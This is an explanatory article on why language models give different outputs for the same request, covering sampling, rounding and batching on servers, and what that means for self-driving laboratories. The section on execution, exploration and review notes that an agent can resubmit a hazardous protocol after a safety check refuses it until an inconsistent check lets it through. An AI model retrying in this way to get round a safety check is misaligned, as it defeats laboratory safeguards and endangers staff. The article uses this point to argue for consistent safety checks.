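# Consistency, reproducibility and predictability of language models in high-stakes science

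## What do consistency, reproducibility and predictability mean for a language model?

A language model is a computer program that generates text. Language models power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, and scientists now also use them to analyse data, write protocols, choose experiments and operate instruments. Unlike a spreadsheet, a language model can give a different result when the same person repeats a request, or when the request is run on a different day or machine. Consistency, reproducibility and predictability describe different aspects of this problem. Scientists used some of these words long before language models existed, and not always in the same sense.

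### How a language model produces text

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model uses all the text so far, including the request, to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software turns the scores into probabilities, picks one token, appends it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Since each pick affects the scores that follow, one different token early in an answer can change everything after it.

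Temperature is the setting that controls how much chance enters each pick. If token *i* has the score *z*ᵢ, its probability at temperature *T* is

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

If three candidate tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the leading token has a probability of about 87% at temperature 0.5, 67% at temperature 1 and 51% at temperature 2. The formula is undefined at temperature 0, so the software takes the most probable token every time, which is called greedy decoding. Dalla Pria, Nelson and Ivanek (2026), in *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash*, report that the temperature in OpenAI's and Google's programming interfaces ranges from 0 to 2, with a default of 1. Users of reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, often cannot set the temperature.

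A deterministic model always gives the same output, token for token, for the same input. Greedy decoding should make a model deterministic, but often doesn't. In *Towards Reproducible LLM Evaluation*, Blackwell, Barry and Cohn (2024) asked six models questions about compass directions at temperature zero, with a fixed seed (the number that starts the random generator) wherever the model accepted one. Variation shrank for most models, but no combination of settings removed it for all of them. Only one model, a small one run on a local computer, always gave identical output under a fixed seed. The remaining variation comes from the arithmetic and scheduling of large servers.

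An agent is a language model that works in steps, calling tools such as code, search or instruments and reacting to what they return. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) describes the usual loop, in which the model receives the task and replies with a structured call containing a tool's name and the values to pass to it. The software runs the call and adds the output to the text the model reads next, and the loop repeats until the model writes a final answer. A small difference in one step therefore alters the input to the next. If one run searches for "enzyme stability" and another for "enzyme half-life", the two may then read different papers. Laboratory instruments also add noise.

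### The properties and their names

A run is one execution of a task by a model or agent, from the request to the final result. Most of the properties below concern how runs compare when conditions stay the same or when something changes.

| Property | Meaning | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | How alike the results are when the same model gets the same request several times under the same settings | Nothing that the user controls |
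| Determinism | Identical input always gives identical output, token for token | Nothing |
| Reproducibility | Whether someone else, or the same person later, can get the same result from the recorded data and procedure | The person or the time, and often the machine |
| Robustness | How little performance changes when the wording, the data format or the tools change in ways that should not matter | The form of the request, or the surroundings |
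| Predictability | How well one can tell beforehand on which tasks the model will succeed and on which it will fail | The task |

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, took consistency, robustness and predictability from aviation, nuclear power and other industries where failures can kill people. They treat all three as independent of raw capability, so a strong system can be erratic even when a weaker one is highly reliable within its limits.

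A model can also have one of these properties without the others. A deterministic model is perfectly consistent when given identical inputs, but its answer may change if the request gains a comma. Determinism also doesn't let anyone know in advance whether an answer will be right. A model can be consistent in its results without being deterministic if it words its answer differently on every run but arrives at the same number each time. Reproducibility depends on the records as well as on the model. If a provider withdraws a model, nobody can rerun last year's analysis on it, however consistent it was.

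### The older scientific vocabulary

Metrology, the science of measurement, separates two situations. Under JCGM's *repeatability condition of measurement* (JCGM is the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology, which maintains the field's international vocabulary), the same operators use the same procedure and the same measuring system in the same place, and repeat the measurement within a short time. Reproducibility conditions, as JCGM defines them, involve different places, operators and measuring systems. The international standard ISO 5725 relates the two in a formula, which *Statistical evaluation of measurement precision in linear dose-response relationships via interlaboratory studies* (2026) sets out:

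σ_R² = σ_L² + σ_r²

Here σ_r² is the variance of repeated measurements within one laboratory, σ_L² is the variance between laboratories, and their sum, σ_R², is the reproducibility variance. If repeated weighings in one laboratory have a standard deviation of 3 milligrams and the standard deviation between laboratories is 4 milligrams, the reproducibility standard deviation is 5 milligrams, but a laboratory that only repeats its own weighings will observe a standard deviation of 3 milligrams.

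Consistency is the counterpart of repeatability. Differences between laboratories also have a counterpart, in differences between services that host the same model. Blackwell and colleagues sent the same 100 questions to GPT-3.5 Turbo 90 times through Microsoft's service and 90 times through OpenAI's, and the mean scores were 0.833 and 0.840. The difference was tiny but statistically significant, and repeating the questions on only one service would not have revealed it.

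Computational science makes a different distinction. The US National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) defines reproducibility as obtaining consistent results from the same data, code and conditions of analysis. Replicability means that a new study of the same question, with its own data, obtains consistent results. Rerunning a recorded model workflow on the original data tests reproducibility. Repeating the experiment at the bench tests replicability, which can fail even if the model behaves identically each time.

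Papers on language models mix these vocabularies. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, use "replicability" when the same data, code and model give the same results, which the National Academies call reproducibility. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance* (2025) adopts the definitions of the Association for Computing Machinery, which reserves "replicability" for a different team getting the same results with materials it built itself. Dalla Pria and colleagues put 15 questions about H5N1 bird flu to two chatbots 30 times each and called the similarity of the answers repeatability. They then reworded each question in five ways and called the similarity across wordings reproducibility, which Rabanser and colleagues would call robustness. Readers who see "reproducible" in such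 a paper do best to check what stayed fixed and what changed, both of which JCGM says a specification should state.

### Four levels of agreement

Consistency, reproducibility and predictability all depend on what counts as "the same result". Two runs can agree in their text, token for token; in their procedure, with the same steps, methods and settings; in their numerical result, within a tolerance that suits the measurement; or in their scientific conclusion. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) examines data analysis by language models at the level of the conclusion.

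Others make similar distinctions. The National Academies expect bitwise identical numbers from most recomputations, but accept results within a range of variation where the numerical methods justify it. *Measuring the State of Open Science in Transportation Using Large Language Models* (2026) cites a division into methods, results and inferential reproducibility, which is close to procedure, result and conclusion. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) says the level needed depends on the purpose. Someone who traces a software bug or audits an incident may need identical tokens. For a model in routine use, task scores that stay within a set tolerance are enough, and a research claim usually depends on stable averages.

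Results can agree at one level and differ at another. For example, a laboratory shines a laser on a material at increasing power, records the light that the material emits, and fits an exponent that describes how steeply the emission grows. For one such dataset, *It's not the Language Model, it's the Tool* (2026) compares two fits with different peak shapes and different spectral windows. The exponents were 1.025 and 1.036, a difference well within the fit uncertainty of 0.027, so the two procedures gave the same result. But if the laboratory reported "faster than proportional growth" whenever the exponent exceeded 1.03, the two fits would lead to opposite conclusions. Two runs can also write an analysis script with identical tokens and get different numbers from it, because the script draws random starting values without a fixed seed.

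Measurements on real models show the same gaps. Yagubyan ran six models ten times on each of 19 office-type tasks, for a total of 1,140 runs. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average similarity was 0.87 for the sequences of tools used and 0.69 for the values passed to those tools. The final texts matched exactly less than 5% of the time. Checking only whether the texts matched would have made these agents look almost completely inconsistent.

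Verma changed one server feature, the reuse of stored computation for requests that begin alike, and had three models solve the same school mathematics problems by greedy decoding. The models' text changed on 34 to 47% of the problems. Between 1.1 and 2.0% of the problems went from right to wrong, but a similar share went from wrong to right, so average accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. These reversals hardly matter for a benchmark score, but they might matter when a laboratory cares about a single sample.

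### Two models with the same accuracy

Two models can both have 80% accuracy on a set of 100 tasks, even if Model A fails the same 20 tasks on every run and Model B fails a new random set of 20 each time.

With Model A, people can divide the work. They test it once against known answers, find the 20 tasks it fails and do those themselves. Model A does the other 80 and gets them all right. This doesn't work with Model B. If people take over the 20 tasks it failed in the test, it will still fail about a fifth of the remaining 80 on the next run. Finding those roughly 16 errors means checking every task, so the model saves little work. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent with a 90% success rate and unpredictable failures may be a useful assistant when a person reviews its work, but still be unacceptable on its own.

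Model A's advantage depends on having a test for which somebody knows the right answers. New tasks also have to resemble the tested ones closely enough for people to recognise the difficult kind, such as any spectrum with overlapping peaks. Consistency means that one test shows how later runs on the same tasks will go, while predictability also requires being able to tell how the model will do on tasks that nobody has tested.

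Model B also has an advantage over Model A, because repetition can correct some of its errors. A user can run it three times per task and take the majority answer. If failures are independent, the probability that at least two of the three runs fail is 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104, so an average of at most about 10 errors remain instead of 20. Voting does not help Model A, because it gives the same wrong answer all three times.

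Real models fall somewhere between the two. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had ten systems judge whether a contract supports a statement, contradicts it or does not mention it. Each system judged 30 statements twelve times, three times in each of four layouts of the request. Two systems, Jev and Qwen-3.5-9B, had almost the same accuracy (79.4% and 79.2%), but Jev was right all twelve times on 23 statements and Qwen on only 18. Accuracy alone would have hidden this difference, although the sample is small and the changing layouts mix robustness with consistency. An agent in *When Agents Commit Too Soon* (2026) comes closer to Model A. Over ten runs per question, it was right every time on 64 questions and wrong every time on 23.

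### Stable and correct are different things

Those 23 questions show that a model can be consistent without being correct. In the contract experiment, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gave the same wrong label all twelve times on 6 of the 30 statements. Zhang and colleagues also ran a control with twelve identical requests, in which Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash never changed its label on any of the 30 statements, although five of its labels were wrong. A user who checked one of those five by repeating the request would have been wrongly reassured. In the main experiment, by contrast, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 changed its answer on 5 statements and gave the same wrong answer every time on only 1.

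Ordinary software has the same weakness. The National Academies point out that a second researcher who reruns code containing a mistake will get a consistent but incorrect result, although sharing the code at least gives others a chance to find the mistake. With language models, the error can also come from the request. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) tested 38 models on a graduate economics exam and added an irrelevant passage to the questions. The probability of a correct answer fell from 0.622 to 0.491, but the answers stayed as consistent as before, so comparing runs would not have revealed the drop.

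Consistency is still some evidence of correctness. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, ran four models ten times on each of 200 questions that required several searches. Models were right 82 to 87% of the time on questions where they took at most two different paths in ten runs, but only 41 to 65% of the time where they took four or more. Much of that gap arises because hard questions produce both more variation and more errors. The most consistent model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was also the most accurate. But 61% of its errors were on questions where it behaved consistently, compared with 25% for the most variable model, Llama 3.1 70B, so repeated runs would have exposed a smaller share of Claude's errors.

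## Why do laboratories need a model that behaves the same way each time?

In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses experiments, machines carry them out, and the software uses the results to choose the next ones. A chatbot user can discard a bad answer and ask again, but in this laboratory machines soon act on a model's output, heating vials and using up samples. Variation in that output can waste material, cause an accident or spoil a comparison between two batches.

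### The cycle of a self-driving laboratory

Self-driving laboratories are older than today's language models. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, traces their design to Eve, a robotic drug-discovery system from 2015. King's definition requires the system to select experiments and interpret the results in a closed loop, as well as automate the work. In 2023, Coscientist, an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4, planned and ran chemical experiments by searching the web, reading technical documentation, writing code and using laboratory automation.

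By 2026, language models were involved in most of the experimental cycle. *La Agente Óptima* (Möller, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that takes a scientist's goal in ordinary language, writes a program for a whole series of experiments (a campaign) and supervises it. The program runs the repetitive loop with fixed settings and returns control to the language model only when a result needs interpretation or the plan has to change. In a five-day campaign on a flow-chemistry robot, which runs reactions in a moving stream of liquid, the system raised the yield from 30% to 59% in 23 experiments. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* describes the A-Lab in Berkeley, California, where an AI agent interprets results and proposes the next round while robots mix, bake and X-ray powders through the night.

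The cycle starts with a representation of the goal, the earlier results and the conditions that the laboratory may vary. In La Agente Óptima, the language model derives these from the scientist's request. Suppose that, for the same request, it allows temperatures up to 80°C in one campaign and up to 120°C in another. If the best yield is at 100°C, the first campaign cannot find it, however well everything else works.

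Many laboratories then choose an experiment using Bayesian optimisation. A statistical model fitted to the results so far predicts the outcome of each untested experiment, along with the uncertainty, and the software picks one that looks promising or informative. In other systems, a language model proposes the experiment. Later choices depend on the data from earlier ones, so a different pick in the first round can change the rest of the campaign.

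The chosen conditions have to be turned into a protocol that specifies volumes, mixing speeds, waiting times and the order of addition. *Agentic AI for Self-Driving Laboratories in Soft Matter* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys work on gels, polymers and similar materials, where the same formulation can give different results depending on the order and timing of the steps. Suppose a model's protocol mixes Monday's gel for two minutes and Tuesday's for five. Tuesday's gel also contains more crosslinker, the ingredient that ties polymer chains together. If Tuesday's gel is stiffer, nobody can tell whether the crosslinker or the mixing caused it.

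During execution, a change in the protocol can do permanent harm, because nobody can uncure a polymer or recover a sample that a test has destroyed. Some changes are also dangerous. Chemists dilute concentrated sulfuric acid by adding it to water, because water poured into the acid can boil and spit. Yet a protocol with the two liquids in the wrong order looks almost identical to the right one. Möller and colleagues put fixed checks between their agent and the flow-chemistry robot. The software rejects conditions outside the robot's current limits, and a technician must certify where each vial is before any chemistry begins.

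Instruments then measure the product, and software turns the raw signal into a number. If the model discards an odd reading as an artefact in one batch and keeps a similar one in the next, part of the difference between the batches comes from the model. Assigning a result to the wrong sample can also distort the comparison. La Agente Óptima also controls RAISE, a robot that mixes liquids and measures the angle at which a droplet meets a surface. RAISE's messages had no identifying numbers, so Möller and colleagues ran its experiments one at a time, and the software checked that the formulation returned with each result matched the one it had sent.

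Finally, the laboratory updates what it knows and the cycle repeats. Language models do not always take the new results into account. Möller and colleagues cite a test in which Gupta and colleagues gave agents randomly shuffled outcomes instead of the real ones. The agents performed about as well as they had with the real outcomes, which indicates that their choices came from what they had learned in training and not from the experiments. If such an agent changes direction halfway through a campaign, it may not be responding to the latest data.

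### How small error rates add up

A model can be very reliable at each step and still fail often over a whole protocol. If each step succeeds with probability *p* and the steps are independent, all *n* steps succeed with probability *p*ⁿ. At 99% per step, a 20-step protocol finishes without error 82% of the time and a 50-step protocol 61% of the time. The model would need a success rate of 99.9% per step to finish 50 steps without error 95% of the time. The same arithmetic applies to agreement between runs. If two runs have a 99% chance of making the same choice at each step, they agree throughout a 20-step protocol 82% of the time, even if neither makes a mistake.

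The risk of an error grows with the number of experiments in a campaign. If a model wrote a new 20-step protocol for each of 23 experiments, the chance that all 460 steps were right would be about 1%. La Agente Óptima avoids much of this risk because the language model writes the campaign program once and the laboratory reuses it. But a mistake in that program could affect every experiment in the same way, so the program should be checked thoroughly before the campaign starts.

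Real steps are rarely independent; for example, errors may share a cause. In an extreme case, a model confuses microlitres with millilitres in one protocol out of 100, gets every step of that protocol wrong and makes no other mistakes. The error rate per step is still 1%, but 99% of 50-step protocols are now free of errors.

One error can also make the next more likely, because an agent reads the record of its earlier steps before it takes another. The 61% chance of an error-free protocol stays the same, but the protocols that fail can contain more errors. Reliability may also decline as a protocol gets longer. If success per step drops to 98% in the second half of a 50-step protocol, the chance of an error-free finish falls to 47%.

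If checks catch nine errors out of ten in time to repeat the step, a 50-step procedure succeeds about 95% of the time, compared with 61% without checks. This only works where the laboratory can repeat the step, so irreversible steps need checks beforehand.

### Variation and trust

A scientist who asks a model a question once sees only one of the answers it could give, and cannot tell how much those answers vary. The model might give that answer 99 times in 100, or only one time in five.

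In a laboratory, the model's variation also mixes with variation in the equipment and materials. Chen and colleagues point out that instruments drift, reagents age and differ between lots, and room conditions change. Suppose repeated runs of a fixed protocol give normally distributed yields with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. Chance alone then produces a drop of 6 points or more about once in 740 runs, so a chemist who sees one has good reason to suspect a bad reagent or a real effect. If the model also alters the protocol between runs, and this adds independent variation with a standard deviation of 4 points, the total standard deviation becomes √(2² + 4²) ≈ 4.5 points. A drop of 6 points or more then happens by chance in about one run in eleven, and the chemist may dismiss a real effect as noise. Without a record of what the model changed, nobody can trace the drop to its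 cause.

This also removes the feedback from which people learn how far to trust a model. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants discuss reasoning questions with a chatbot instructed to argue for right or wrong answers. Participants who learned the correct answer after each conversation came to rely more on a chatbot that was always right than on one that was always wrong (67% against 21% of the time). Without this feedback, participants did not learn to tell the two apart, and the always-wrong chatbot still persuaded them 48% of the time. Jones and colleagues note that feedback in real life often arrives late or has several possible causes, as it does for the chemist with the low yield.

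People without feedback can still notice when answers conflict. In *One vs. Many*, Lee, Son and colleagues (2024) asked 252 people which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science, then showed them one, two or three AI-written passages that named either the United Kingdom (the correct answer) or Germany. Among participants whose first guess differed from the AI's answer, 54 out of 57 switched to that answer after seeing a single passage or several that agreed, but only 38 out of 54 switched to the majority answer after seeing three passages that conflicted.

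Participants who saw conflicting passages also rated the AI as less capable. Those who saw two conflicting passages scored better on questions about the text after adjustment for other differences, and several said the conflict had made them think harder. Those who saw three passages showed no such gain. When the passages agreed, participants tended to believe them even if they were wrong. Of 19 people who first guessed correctly and then saw only wrong passages, 18 gave up the right answer.

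Contradictions within a single answer have a similar effect. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, found that participants accepted wrong answers 83.3% of the time when the explanation was consistent and 69.7% when it contradicted itself. In a later experiment with 604 people, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, measured 85% agreement with consistent answers and 62% with inconsistent ones. Whether the answer was correct made no clear difference.

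The participants in these experiments were mostly students and online workers who faced questions outside their knowledge, so scientists may do better in their own field. Still, people seem to take consistency as a sign of truth and inconsistency as a warning. A laboratory that makes its model more consistent removes that warning, so it needs to test the model against known answers instead.

### Experiments vary too

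Laboratories cannot demand zero variation from a model, because experiments themselves vary. Stanford University's *Study finds reproducibility is key to AI-driven science* describes a 2026 comparison in which four American laboratories tested the same rhodium catalyst, which turns carbon dioxide into carbon monoxide as a first step towards fuel. Although the teams had agreed on protocols beforehand, they produced different amounts of carbon monoxide and of methane, an unwanted by-product. They reviewed their methods and found a handful of causes, one of the biggest being how hard each team shook or stirred the mixture. The results became more consistent after further standardisation.

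The four teams ran these tests to produce training data for AI models, and the differences did not come from a language model. But a model might fill in a detail like stirring differently on each run if the request doesn't specify it. The teams found the cause by comparing their methods. A laboratory can only do the same with a model if it keeps the exact protocol of every run.

A more realistic standard is to compare the model's variation with the experiment's own. Since independent variances add, a model whose standard deviation is a third of the experiment's raises the total standard deviation by only about 5%, while one whose standard deviation equals the experiment's raises it by 41%. In the first case, better control of the stirring would probably help more than a steadier model. The model's variation matters more as experiments get more precise. RAISE reduced measurement variability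 by 20 to 62% compared with the conventional instrument, depending on the surface, so the same variation in a model would account for a larger share of the total. This standard suits numerical results but not hazards, since a dangerous action that occurs once in 1,000 runs barely affects a standard deviation.

### Execution, exploration and review

Laboratories need a model to behave the same way each time it carries out experiments, analyses data or checks safety. Two samples are only comparable if the laboratory treats and analyses them in the same way. Inconsistency is even worse in a safety check, because an agent can resubmit a protocol after a refusal. If the check blocks a hazardous protocol 90% of the time and each attempt is independent, the protocol has more than a 50% chance of getting through within seven attempts.

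Hypothesis generation benefits from variety, because repeating a suggestion adds nothing. Möller and colleagues describe a search for a catalyst with 25 adjustable dimensions, in which a language model concentrated on a narrow group of formulations. With the same budget of 160 experiments, a team of experts tried more diverse formulations and found a catalyst that was on average more active than those from two separate runs of the model. Sameness can also reduce users' trust. In *How Researchers Navigate Accountability, Transparency, and Trust When Using AI Tools* (2026), researchers who thought aloud while they worked found AI outputs generic and shallow, and were unsure how far to trust them even when the facts were right.

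Random variation does not guarantee useful variety, however, because ten runs may produce the same idea in different words. Once a laboratory starts testing the ideas, it needs a fixed protocol and analysis to compare them fairly.

How much variation is acceptable also depends on whether a person reviews the work. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) distinguishes between systems that only recommend, systems that take reversible actions with approval, and systems that act directly. When a system acts directly, a change in its behaviour can affect the samples rather than just taking up a reviewer's time. Zhu and Cai conclude that evidence up to August 2026 shows self-driving laboratories can work within set limits, but does not show that they are reliable unattended. Companies are cautious with agents in general. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (Ferreira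 da Silva, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of agents in everyday use, most of which ran only a handful of steps before a person intervened.

Human attention is slow, though, and speed is a main reason to automate. In the catalyst search, the experts spent 34.7 person-hours on reasoning, or about 13 minutes per experiment, while the agent took about one hour for all of them. In another project, an OpenAI agent ran more than 36,000 reactions in Ginkgo Bioworks' robotic laboratory. Spending 13 minutes on each reaction would take a person about 7,800 hours, or almost four working years.

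Without review, however, some errors go unnoticed. In the catalyst search, only human inspection caught the model's reasoning errors. Review can also come too late. In 2023, the A-Lab's researchers reported dozens of new materials in *Nature*, and had to correct the paper after outsiders questioned whether the materials were new. At night, a jammed rack or a spilled sample stops the A-Lab's machines and alerts a graduate student, who can log in remotely. A protocol that differs from the previous day's but runs smoothly would not set off this alert, so an unattended laboratory would have to compare the protocol with an approved version.

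## Why does the same prompt give different answers?

A laboratory can send a model the same request every night and still receive different protocols. One reason is that the software usually picks each token partly at random. The other is that the model's arithmetic can change slightly with the number of requests the server is handling. Users can turn off the random choice on some models, but only the server's operator can control the arithmetic.

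### Sampling

Engineers call the random choice of tokens sampling. The software gives each candidate token a stretch of the scale from 0 to 1 whose length equals the token's probability. It then draws a random number and takes the token whose stretch contains it. If three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0 and the temperature is 1, their stretches run from 0 to 0.67, from 0.67 to 0.91 and from 0.91 to 1, so a draw of 0.7 selects the token with the score of 1. Two runs choose the same token at this step 51% of the time, and 77% of the time if the temperature is 0.5.

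Most steps in a real text have fewer plausible next tokens than this one, but even rare differences add up over a long answer. Two other settings can narrow the choice. Top-k keeps only the *k* most probable tokens, and top-p keeps the smallest group of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*.

A fixed seed makes the software draw the same random numbers each time, so sampling is repeatable as long as the probabilities are also the same. If the probabilities shift slightly, a draw near the boundary between two tokens can select a different one. For example, if rounding moves one boundary by 0.001 at every step, each draw has a 1 in 1,000 chance of selecting a different token, and an answer of 1,000 tokens has a 63% chance of containing at least one such draw.

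### Rounding and the order of addition

At temperature zero, the software picks the token with the highest score and draws no random numbers, so any variation must come from the scores. A model computes the scores by multiplying and adding many numbers. Computers store each number with limited digits and round after each addition, so the total depends on the order in which they are added.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Horace He, Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) gives the example of a computer that keeps three significant digits. It adds 1230 and 23.4 to get 1253.4, which it rounds to 1250. Adding another 23.4 gives 1273.4, which it rounds to 1270. But if it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 46.8, and 1230 + 46.8 = 1276.8, which it rounds to 1280. Real computers keep more digits and use binary numbers, but the order of addition can still change the total. When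 Horace He added eight numbers in thousands of random orders, he got 102 different totals.

The size of the rounding error depends on the number format. Most large models run in a 16-bit format called BF16, which keeps between two and three decimal digits. FP16, also 16-bit, keeps about three, and the 32-bit format FP32 keeps about seven. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. The next number above 1 in BF16 is about 1.0078. If the computer starts with 1 and adds the small numbers separately, the total rounds back to 1 each time. If it adds the small numbers together first, their sum of 0.0043 is more than half the gap between 1 and 1.0078, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. In FP32, both orders give the same result.

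### How a busy server changes the order

A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, because a GPU (the processor that runs most large models) can handle many requests in little more time than one. Modern servers add new requests to the batch and remove finished ones after each step, so the batch size can change many times while a model writes a single answer.

The batch size affects how a GPU divides its work. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a GPU with two processing units that must add four numbers, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, for each request. With one request, the GPU splits the sum to keep both units busy and calculates (*a* + *b*) + (*c* + *d*). With four requests, each unit can take whole requests and add the numbers in sequence, as ((*a* + *b*) + *c*) + *d*. Because of rounding, the two totals can differ. The same thing happens in the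 model's matrix multiplications and in attention, the operation that combines information from earlier tokens.

Thinking Machines Lab argues that the timing of a GPU's parallel threads does not explain why the order of addition changes in language models. Others, including Yuan and colleagues, attribute the change to thread scheduling. In their explanation, each thread adds its part to the total as soon as it finishes, so the order depends on which thread is fastest. Some GPU programs do work this way, but the ones that generate text normally combine their partial sums in a fixed order. When Horace He multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, the results were identical every time.

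A server that processed exactly the same batches again would therefore give the same outputs. But each user controls and sees only their own request in a batch, so the variation looks random. This explanation also applies to servers that use processors other than GPUs, because their batch sizes change too.

The same prompt can give different answers even when the batch size stays the same. Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026), in *BlockLock*, ran one prompt repeatedly on an Nvidia H100 GPU with greedy decoding and no other requests in the batch. With Nvidia's default software for attention, they got two or three different texts. When they switched that software off, every run produced the same text. They did not establish whether thread timing was responsible.

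### How a rounding error becomes a different text

A tiny change in the scores affects greedy decoding only when two tokens are almost tied for first place. In one of the H100 runs, a score changed from 24.625 to 24.5 at step 280, the smallest change BF16 can represent at that magnitude, and this reversed the order of the two leading tokens. Yuan and colleagues show a similar case, where one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, but on a different configuration "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%.

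A single different token can change the rest of an answer, because the model chooses each token based on the text so far. Thinking Machines Lab gave the open model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and had it write 1,000 tokens each time. The model produced 80 distinct texts, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, which included Feynman's date of birth. At the next token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Both are correct, since Queens is part of New York City, but the texts split many more times after that.

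In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests one at a time on a small Llama model, then repeated them on a server handling several at once. The two answers to each request were typically identical for the first few hundred tokens. After the first difference, most pairs had almost no further passages in common.

Long answers are more likely to differ between runs because they contain more points where the most likely next tokens could be nearly tied. Reasoning models often write thousands of tokens before they answer, and Yuan and colleagues found that these models' top candidates for the next token often have nearly equal probabilities.

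Even when the text changes, the final answer often stays the same. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, had Qwen3-30B solve 1,319 school mathematics problems by greedy decoding while the server was lightly loaded, busy and overloaded. The text changed on 790 problems (60%), but the final answer changed on only 33 (2.5%), and accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0%. Even rare changes can matter when an agent acts on the output. Qi and colleagues tested 188 requests that required the model to call a tool, and on two, a different batch changed the call.

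### Results across hardware

Yuan and colleagues studied how an evaluation's results change when someone else repeats it on different equipment. They ran four models with greedy decoding on twelve configurations, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32. They repeated this in all three number formats. The table gives the results for AIME'24, a set of 30 difficult competition problems. The first number in each cell is the standard deviation of accuracy across the twelve configurations, in percentage points. The second is the standard deviation of answer length in tokens, averaged over the problems.

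| Model | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 / 9,190 | 5.74 / 5,990 | 0 / 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 / 9,349 | 6.00 / 7,822 | 0 / 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 / 211 | 0 / 48 | 0 / 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 / 119 | 1.30 / 50 | 0 / 0 |

For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B in BF16, a standard deviation of 9.15 points is almost three problems out of 30. Someone who compared two methods on different machines could easily mistake a difference of that size for progress. FP16 usually made accuracy more stable, but one of the reasoning models was less stable in FP16 than in BF16.

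Accuracy on AIME'24 is unusually unstable partly because the benchmark has so few problems. On MATH500, which has 500, the standard deviation of the same DeepSeek model's accuracy was only 1.04 points in BF16 and 0.12 in FP32. The text of more than 90% of the BF16 answers still differed between configurations, compared with 2.2% in FP32.

### Results from hosted services

Most users cannot choose the hardware, because they reach a model through a provider's programming interface. In *Non-Determinism of “Deterministic” LLM System Settings in Hosted Environments*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2025) tested five models through such interfaces in February 2025. They ran eight sets of multiple-choice questions ten times each, with the temperature at zero and a fixed seed. Accuracy differed by up to 15 percentage points between the best and worst of the ten runs.

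OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 100 college mathematics questions ten times each. It did not produce identical text in all ten runs for any question, and it chose the same option every time on only half of the questions. On short logic puzzles, it chose the same option every time on 99.6% of the questions, but the full text matched on only 36.8%. The least stable model was Mixtral-8x7B, which answered 75% of the mathematics questions correctly at least once but only 3% correctly in all ten runs.

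Atil and colleagues could not see inside the providers' servers, so they could only suggest why the answers varied. But when they ran one of the models, Llama-3-8B, on their own GPUs without the usual techniques for speeding up a server, it was deterministic. This fits the idea that shared servers cause much of the variation. The models they tested are now old, and the effect may be larger or smaller in newer ones.

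Messina and Scotta (2026), in *Introducing Background Temperature to Characterise Hidden Randomness in Large Language Models*, propose expressing such variation as a single number. They run a stable local model at many temperatures and record how often its answers to the same question are identical. Then they repeat the questions on a hosted model set to temperature zero and find the local temperature that gives the most similar pattern. The average of this matching temperature over different server conditions is the hosted model's background temperature. A value of 0.1 would mean that the hosted model varies about as much at temperature zero as the local model does at 0.1. The estimate depends on the local model, so they recommend averaging over several local models.

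### Deterministic servers and what they cost

One remedy is to keep the order of addition the same at every batch size. Thinking Machines Lab did this by writing batch-invariant versions of kernels, the programs that a GPU runs for operations such as matrix multiplication. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. They are slower, however, because a kernel with a fixed order cannot adapt to the batch, and may leave parts of the GPU idle when the batch is small or do unnecessary work when it is large. In a 2025 test on one GPU, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the default kernels and 55 seconds with the batch-invariant ones, or 42 seconds after an improvement to the attention kernel.

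Servers that use this approach slow down every request in a batch if one needs to be deterministic. Gond and colleagues measured 931 tokens per second for eleven ordinary requests. When one of the eleven needed a deterministic answer, the total fell to about 415. Their alternative, LLM-42, generates tokens with the fast kernels and then checks them in groups of fixed size, which keeps the order of addition constant. If a token doesn't match, the server resumes from the last one that did. More than half of the requests needed no correction, and requests that don't need determinism skip the check.

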